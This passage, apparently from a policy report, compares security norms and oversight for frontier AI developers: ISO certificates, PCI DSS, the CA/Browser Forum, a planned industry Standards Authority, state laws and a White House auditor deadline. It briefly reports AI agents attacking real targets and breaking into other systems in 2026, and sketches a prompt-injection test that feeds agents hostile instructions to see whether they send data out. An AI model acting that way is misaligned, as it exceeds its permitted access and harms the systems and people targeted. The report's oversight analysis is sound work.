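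OpenAI describes its certificates in the most detail. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the systems that support its API and its ChatGPT products for businesses and education. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers models, consumer products and business products. Anthropic gives a shorter description, as does Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, though Google Cloud also lists the services its audits cover. The evidence for Alibaba Cloud comes from two certifiers, BSI and the China Quality Certification Centre, which published *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024).

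| Developer | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API and products for businesses and education | Consumer and business products, and models |
| Anthropic | Commercial products | AI management system, since January 2025 |
| Google | Cloud services, including Gemini Enterprise | Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Alibaba Cloud | Cloud services, including its Model Studio | AI management system, since August 2024 |
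| Mistral | States that it complies, without giving the scope | No certificate found |
| xAI | No certificate found | No certificate found |

Microsoft also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, and IBM has one for its Granite language models. Mistral's information on certification comes from a help page, *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*. xAI is now called SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* lists many security measures but no ISO certificate, though xAI's *Security* says the company complies with SOC 2 Type 2, an American scheme in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

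Certificates largely cover the products that businesses buy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 27001 for at least six of the company's eight business products and omits the consumer version of ChatGPT. Corporate buyers such as banks ask for certificates, but people using ChatGPT at home almost never do.

This matters for the theft of model weights because none of these descriptions includes the research systems on which a developer trains its unreleased models. The full certificates may cover more than the summaries do, and a released model's weights have to be on the servers that run it for customers. But a buyer shouldn't assume from a developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certification that an assessor has examined how the developer protects its unreleased models.

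Assessors also check only a sample of a company's work, which limits the assurance a certificate can give. The *Cloud QMS Master Certificate* (2026) from EY CertifyPoint, one of Google's certifiers, covers a different standard, on quality management, and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

Certified companies can still make serious mistakes. Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited assessor, in January 2025, and Anthropic (2025) calls it independent validation of its approach to risk. Buyers can also look it up in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). Eighteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had let its models attack real targets during tests. One failure doesn't show that the management system was useless, because nobody knows how many other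 errors it prevented. Certificates also don't match experts' views of frontier safety very closely. Alibaba Cloud has both the certificate and a STAR listing, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a D-, partly because it had published no safety framework.

OpenAI also follows an older standard, the payment card industry's PCI DSS, but only for the parts of ChatGPT that help process payments. Card companies require it only for those parts.

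### Three older security norms

PCI DSS is one of three older security norms with a long enough history to show what makes organisations adopt them.

| Norm | Who wrote it | First version | Who insists on it | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB | 2004 | Card companies, through merchants' banks | Binds almost any business that handles card data |
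| ISO/IEC 27001 | Delegates at ISO and IEC, starting from a British standard | 2005 | Business customers and public buyers | More than 70,000 certificates in 2022 |
| CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements | Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates | 2011 | Browser makers | Binds every issuer that the main browsers trust |

To accept cards, a merchant needs a contract with a bank, and the bank's agreement with the card companies requires the bank to make the merchant follow PCI DSS. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while small ones usually assess themselves with a questionnaire.

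Two years after the standard appeared, many large merchants still hadn't shown that they complied. In December 2006, Visa announced fines for American banks of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline the following year, along with $20 million in rewards for those that complied. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that more than three-quarters of its largest US merchants had shown compliance. The requirements had changed little, so the fines and rewards probably account for much of the increase. But the retailer TJX also disclosed a huge theft of card data in January 2007, which must have frightened some merchants into acting.

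The evidence that PCI DSS improved security is less clear. Assessors found the retailer Target compliant in September 2013, and within about three months criminals had stolen the details of 40 million of its customers' cards. Compliance also tends to lapse between yearly assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that the share maintaining full compliance fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. Verizon has also found that breached companies were usually not fully compliant at the time, but investigators look much harder for failures after a theft than assessors do in an ordinary assessment.

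ISO/IEC 27001 began much as ETSI's AI standard did. The British government and a group of large companies wrote a code of practice in the early 1990s, BSI turned it into a national standard in 1995, and ISO and IEC published the international version in 2005. ISO's surveys counted about 5,800 certificates in 2006 and more than 70,000 in 2022, but most companies in the world still have none.

Organisations in Japan held well over half of the certificates in 2006. Companies in every country had access to the same text from the same formal bodies, so the channel can't explain the difference. Japan had a national certification scheme with government support, and its public agencies often asked suppliers for a certificate.

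Researchers have studied the effect of certification on profits and reputation more than its effect on security. That effect is hard to measure because companies that already take security seriously are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have had fewer breaches anyway. Certified companies may also detect more attacks, which would make them look less secure.

The CA/Browser Forum is a consortium of browser makers and certificate authorities, the companies that issue digital certificates to websites. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks its certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. (These certificates are unrelated to ISO's.) The Forum writes rules for issuing certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts.

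A certificate authority that breaks the rules can lose its business. In 2011, an intruder used the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

A dispute over how long certificates should last shows that browser makers can impose a rule the Forum has rejected. In 2019, the Forum voted on reducing the maximum from 825 days to 398, so that old or stolen certificates would expire sooner. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but about two-thirds of the voting authorities opposed it, and it failed. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer certificates issued from September 2020. Google and Mozilla followed, and the authorities had to adopt the shorter limit.

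Anyone can inspect website certificates, which makes compliance unusually easy to measure. A 2018 study by Deepak Kumar and colleagues used software to check certificates against the Forum's rules and related technical standards. The number of errors had fallen sharply since 2012, and only 0.02% of the certificates issued in 2017 contained one. But the improvement came largely from a few big authorities that consistently issued correct certificates, while many small ones kept making mistakes. Most such errors don't lead to an attack, so the study is a better measure of how carefully authorities follow the rules than of safety.

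In these three cases, the rules of two private groups covered almost all of their markets, while the formal standard spread more gradually. One might expect the opposite from the British survey of AI security firms. Visa and Apple could each shut a company out of a market, so it mattered little that neither PCI DSS nor the Forum's rules came from a formal standards body.

AI security has no obvious gatekeeper yet that can make organisations adopt a norm. Roberts and Ziosi describe how a dominant buyer can change a whole supply chain by demanding certification, which some scholars call the "New Walmart Effect". They expect this to be harder in AI, because so many industries use the same models that no single buyer has much power over the developers. Some narrower practices do have possible gatekeepers. A site like Hugging Face could refuse to host unsigned models, which would probably increase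 adoption of CoSAI's signing guidance more than further publicity would.

### Why adoption figures can mislead

Suppose a researcher asks 200 companies whether they have implemented the rule from the earlier example, which requires an agent to get a person's approval before sending anything to a new address. Half the companies learned of the rule from a formal standard and half from a consortium's guide. In the survey, 65 companies in the first group have implemented it, compared with 35 in the second. The illustrative numbers below show how this gap could arise even if the channel made no difference.

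| Where the company learned of the rule | Implemented it, if a customer demands it | Implemented it, if no customer does | Implemented it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 65 of 100 |
| Consortium guide | 15 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 35 of 100 |

Three-quarters of the companies with a demanding customer have implemented the rule, compared with a quarter of the other companies, and these rates are the same for readers of either document. The formal standard looks nearly twice as effective only because more of its readers sell to demanding customers.

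Formal standards can still increase adoption. A bank may demand the rule only because it appears in a formal standard that its lawyers recognise, in which case the standard caused the extra adoption. PCI DSS shows that a powerful enough buyer can get its own standard adopted without formal status, but a hospital with ten suppliers can't write a standard and make the industry follow it. Formal standards may therefore help most in markets where no single customer dominates.

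The same problem affects the evidence for consortia. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study. Membership may have helped, since the Forum exists partly to spread good practice. But its members are also among the largest and most closely watched AI companies, and they have the resources to publish a lot of evidence about themselves. Companies that signed the White House commitments early also scored higher, and most of the Forum's members were early signatories, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of signing early.

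Existing practice can also lead a company to adopt a norm, as with the security firms whose services already did what the British codes recommend. Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its *Voluntary commitments*, next to safety work it did for other reasons. A company with good routines needs to change less to pass an assessment, so it is more likely to apply for one.

Norms that spread through direct partnerships are the hardest for researchers to count. If Birch restricts its agents after Alder's call, no public document records where the idea came from. If a survey asks Birch which guidance it follows, Birch will probably answer "our own internal processes", which was the second most common answer among the British AI security firms. Some of those processes must include things that engineers learned from friends, former employers or confidential briefings. Nobody knows how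 many, so the low visibility of private norms is not evidence that companies adopt them either rarely or often.

DSIT's survey provides limited evidence about what would raise adoption, because the consultants asked AI security firms what would lead them to offer more services, and a hospital may have quite different reasons for not following the code. Most firms named client demand and legislation. Individual firms also suggested that buyers should write the code into their purchasing rules or that insurers should demand it. None of the AI security firms blamed cost or time for the gaps in what they sold. The consultants recommend aiming publicity, incentives or enforcement at technology producers and their customers.

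### A study that could separate the causes

A group of banks that planned to require all their suppliers to follow the approval rule could run a useful experiment at little extra cost. If they had 600 suppliers that use agents, they could draw lots to choose 300 that must comply this year and give the other 300 until next year.

The researchers also divide each half at random into three groups. Every supplier gets the same technical advice, but one group hears it privately from an engineer at another company, another reads it in a consortium's guide, and the last reads it in a formal standard. The advice must be a rule that appears in both kinds of document, because otherwise the researchers would have to mislead the suppliers about its origin.

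After nine months, the researchers measure all four levels of adoption. They ask staff whether they know the rule, look for it in the company's policies, and inspect the agents' settings. With each supplier's permission, testers also give its agent a document containing hostile instructions and see whether it sends dummy data to a new address. This test is needed because a supplier can switch the rule on but configure it badly.

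If the banks' demand raises implementation by the same amount in all three groups, and their implementation rates are otherwise similar, then customer demand explains adoption rather than the channel. If the private briefings work best among suppliers that are under no pressure, suppliers learn something from direct contact that they don't get from documents. With 300 suppliers facing the banks' demand, 300 not facing it, and about a third of them implementing the rule, the researchers could reliably detect an effect of about 11 percentage points from the demand. They could only detect larger differences between the three channels, because each of those groups has only 200 suppliers.

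The experiment still would not show whether banks prefer to demand formal standards. To test that, researchers could show several hundred purchasing managers the same rule, with its origin described in different ways, and ask which version they would put in a contract. Records of real contracts would be better evidence, if enough banks shared them.

None of this would work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups. A researcher they trusted could instead track perhaps 20 security practices at six companies, noting when each company adopted a practice, where its engineers first heard of it, and whether a customer, insurer or government had asked for it. The companies would have to record this at the time, because an engineer asked two years later may well remember the published standard but not the phone call in which they first heard of the practice.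 The researcher could then publish the totals for each channel without naming any company or describing any defence.

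## Who checks compliance and who is left out

No bank or browser maker can shut a frontier developer out of its market for ignoring a security norm, so somebody else has to check whether these companies follow the practices they publish. By late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, three US states had passed laws on frontier AI, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

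### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

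The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). None of these functions specifically concerns guarding model weights, though incident reporting could cover agents that break into other systems, as several did in the summer of 2026.

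The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. But too few Trump administration officials backed the executive order the White House had drafted, so the companies decided to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December, there was no public sign of a launch, and the companies had not explained who could join, how members would vote, or what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

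Meta may stay out of the industry standards body under discussion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### What FINRA can do that a voluntary body can't

The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can check or discipline them. Members' fees fund most of its work.

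FINRA's power comes from the law. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA can demand a member's records, question its staff, and fine, suspend or expel it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

Even FINRA's fines depend on its power to exclude firms. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a fine, but firms still have a reason to pay, because FINRA can bar them from the business if they don't. In 2024, another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that wants to close a company down therefore needs a government agency's backing.

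An example with illustrative figures shows why voluntary membership is so much weaker. Suppose an industry body requires Alder to guard its model weights with measures that cost $20 million a year. The body has a 50% chance of catching a violation and fines violators $100 million.

| What Alder does | Cost if membership is voluntary ($ million) | Cost if the law requires membership ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
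| Follows the rule | 20 | 20 |
| Stays and breaks the rule | ½ × 100 = 50 | ½ × 100 = 50 |
| Leaves the body | 10, in lost reputation | 500, in lost business |

Alder follows the rule if the law requires membership, but otherwise it leaves the body. A larger fine would not change this, because Alder would leave before paying it. A voluntary body can therefore enforce only rules that cost Alder less than the $10 million cost of leaving.

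Customers, insurers and governments could make being a non-member more damaging by refusing to deal with companies outside the group. The founders would have more trouble doing this, because an agreement among competitors to boycott other companies could break competition law.

### The argument over self-regulation

The companies' best argument is that they have the money and the people. Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the funding to attract good engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The three companies also asked for federal oversight and didn't get it. This counts against the suspicion that they designed the Authority to keep the government away, though the body they are now building is unsupervised.

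Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to how few companies are writing them. Gomez competes with all three founders, so he has an interest in the outcome. His objection is still serious, because a testing standard that suits a company with thousands of engineers could be too expensive for a company like Cohere. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised self-regulation.

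The plan to certify auditors creates the most obvious conflict of interest. If three companies decide who is qualified to audit them, an auditor that criticises one of them could lose its certificate as well as its fee. American accountants had a similar problem. Their profession largely supervised itself until 2002, when Congress responded to the scandals at Enron and WorldCom by creating a separate board, under the SEC, to inspect the auditors of public companies.

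The founders could reduce the conflict by giving outsiders a majority on the Authority's board. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members.

Formal standards bodies don't fully avoid the problem either. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, and companies choose and pay their own certifiers. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. This gives buyers some protection, but it doesn't stop a company from looking for a lenient certifier.

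### What made security rules stick in other industries

Other US industries have already tried both industry-run and government-run checks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, looked at how these worked. It sought cases that applied to private organisations in the US but differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether taking part was compulsory.

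The study reports reviewing seven sets of rules but lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors' cybersecurity, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards. It also included interviews with 17 people in early 2025, few of whom worked for AI developers.

Mitch and colleagues found four things that the rules needed in order to work:

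- a body in charge with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- independent checks on whether organisations meet them
- consequences for those that don't

Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and more security gaps appeared. The rules also met less resistance when they matched an organisation's risks and resources, and when the people who had to follow them had helped write them.

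The electricity grid's history is the closest precedent for the Standards Authority. In 1965, a power failure left more than 30 million people in the US and Canada without electricity. The industry then set up a body, now called NERC, to run voluntary reliability rules. Some companies didn't fully follow the rules, and NERC asked for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, and NERC can now penalise companies that break its rules. NERC's industry experts still draft the rules, but a federal agency has to approve them.

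This history supports the companies' claim that an industry body can write useful security rules, but it took about 40 years and another disaster for the industry to get a way to enforce them.

Companies' own statements about their security have proved unreliable. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked basic measures, such as two-step login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win work. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing organisations that nobody had complained about.

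Government supervisors also had failures. Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years. Approvals for cloud services were so slow that some federal agencies used unapproved services.

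Mitch and colleagues set out four options for frontier AI and judge how each would perform.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sets and enforces standards for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| The government buys AI only from developers it has authorised | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry consortium certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
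| Companies regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence and testing | Low | Low | Low |

The study doesn't recommend one option for every situation. It argues that binding rules make sense if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller. There was too little public data on how secure these industries became to say which approach worked best, so the ratings are informed judgements, and the study is better evidence about what makes organisations comply than about what makes them secure.

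Under the consortium option, a developer would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit. A committee would then review the results and list certified companies in a public register. The consortium could suspend a company's certificate and publish the reason. This goes well beyond what the reports on the Standards Authority describe, since they mention certificates for auditors but not for developers.

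### How state laws turn company practice into duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights. A developer that violates its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so voluntary commitments become legally enforceable once the developer includes them in the framework.

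The company still decides most of what to promise. It can weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may also leave out details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Leaving out details is reasonable when a company describes how it watches for spies, but it prevents outsiders from checking the description.

The duty to report critical safety incidents covers the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied Alder's weights and no one was killed or injured as a result, Alder might not have to tell California.

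The expert report that shaped California's SB 53 went further than the law on outside checks. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says the report called third-party risk assessments essential and listed cybersecurity among the subjects on which developers should be open with the public. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but not to undergo an audit.

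| Measure | Main duties of large developers | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | State enforcement | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State enforcement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
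| White House accord | Voluntary pledges on monitoring and internal controls | An auditor that the company hires | 31 December 2026 for hiring |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how California should implement SB 53. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards because they have much of the expertise, and the government verifies what they say. Ziosi and her co-authors see this as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

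California also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. The level of detail matters most for security, because the state can't verify a vague promise.

The Carnegie paper is well informed but not entirely detached. One of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert report behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has since joined OpenAI.

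### The White House deadline

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and the newsletter Transformer covered the new deadline for auditors the next day (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

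By 31 December, each company is due to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. The pledges are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six signatories.

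The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are a direct response to the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. The published commitments don't mention theft of weights.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. California has also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI developers, according to the paper.

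### Which norms an auditor would apply

An auditor can begin with the company's own framework. Suppose Alder's framework limits access to its model weights to staff with a current need, and requires a manager to review the access list every three months. The auditor can get the list, pick 30 names, ask what each person needs the weights for, and look for the dates of the last four reviews. If the framework requires only "appropriate" access, the auditor has to find a more specific norm elsewhere.

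SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer uses national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This covers all published norms, whether they come from NIST, ISO or a consortium, but the law has no rule for which should prevail if they conflict.

Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different documents, including NIST's catalogue of security controls, ISO/IEC 42001, guidance from the US National Security Agency, and an earlier RAND report that sets out five levels of protection for model weights. Two careful auditors using different documents could therefore reach conclusions that nobody can compare.

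For most of an audit, an auditor could combine norms from different channels. They could use ISO/IEC 27001 to check how a company manages access to its servers, ETSI's standard to check its records of training data, and CoSAI's guidance to check how it signs models. RAND's levels are the most useful of these for model weights, because they start from which attackers a company needs to stop. Auditors have less guidance on containing a capable agent. NIST, NSA and CISA have published ten practices, but these leave out many technical details an auditor would want to test.

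The federal government has written a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but auditors and smaller developers can't use it until they can see the text. The government finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Good auditors are also scarce. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people are qualified for a strong system such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, where auditors would see models before release and could question the companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will make the shortage worse, and the people best able to do the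 work may have recently worked for one of those companies.

Government testers are not necessarily independent either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That might make it harder to publish findings that embarrass the administration or a favoured company. Outside tests also achieve little if a company can ignore the results, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues about pre-release tests.

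### Who takes part in each channel

Checking compliance can't fix a norm that suits only the people who wrote it. Company collaborations and formal standards bodies differ a good deal in who they allow to take part.

| Group | Direct partnerships | Consortia | Formal standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Only if a larger partner picks them | Can often contribute free; board seats usually cost money | Can comment through national organisations or join ETSI |
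| Developers of open models | Few known examples | Well represented in the Open Secure AI Alliance | Same rights as other companies |
| Civil society | Rarely | Can comment on public drafts | Can join national committees; some groups have EU funding |
| Independent researchers | As invited testers | Can contribute to open projects | As experts, if a national organisation names them |
| Countries outside the US and Europe | Only through chosen organisations | Only through companies and individuals | One vote each at ISO and IEC, if they join the committee |

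Small firms are often at a disadvantage even when the rules allow them to take part. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees found the security rules for defence work a barrier to entry, and that small health care providers struggled to carry out required risk assessments. The state AI laws avoid this by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small firm may still have to meet the same norms if a large customer puts them in a contract, and it will probably have had no say in them.

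Cohere's role depended on the channel. One of its employees helped lead CoSAI's work on signing models, to which anyone could contribute, but Cohere was not among the three companies that planned the Standards Authority.

Developers of open models have a particular reason to want a say in standards. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't limit how fast people query it, watch for suspicious accounts or withdraw it after an incident. If companies with closed models wrote a standard that required all three, they could easily comply but open developers could not. The Open Secure AI Alliance could have the opposite bias, since its members accept that open models are essential to security.

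### Company influence in European committees

Formal bodies have the fairest rules on paper, but companies supply many of the people who write the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the anti-lobbying campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. It reported that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, while only about one in ten came from civil society.

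These figures count who attends but don't measure how much influence each attendee has. Companies disagree with each other, and some are small European firms with little in common with Google or Microsoft. A committee on AI also needs people who have built AI systems, and most of them work for companies.

In reply, CEN and CENELEC can point to the public enquiry, the national vote and what they describe as record participation in the AI committee. EU law also requires the standards organisations to encourage small firms, consumers and trade unions to take part, and the EU helps fund groups that represent them.

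This is a good answer to the charge that companies control the vote. It is less convincing on drafting, because an expert whose employer pays for months of meetings can settle most of the wording before a consumer group sees it. The emergency measures of October 2025 probably increased this advantage by leaving the most delayed drafts to a small group. They also weakened the answer about voting by letting a standard skip its final vote. Outsiders can't easily judge how much difference this made, because much of the drafting is private.

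### Countries outside the US and Europe

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum and all three founders of the planned Standards Authority are American companies. Other governments have noticed, and 21 countries and the EU called on 22 September 2026 for international oversight of frontier AI.

ISO and IEC give such countries the most formal influence, because each country on a committee has one vote. But well over 100 countries had no place on the AI committee that Roberts and Ziosi studied, even as observers. A country that joins also has to support its experts while they learn the process, which takes newcomers a long time. Large technology companies can afford this more easily.
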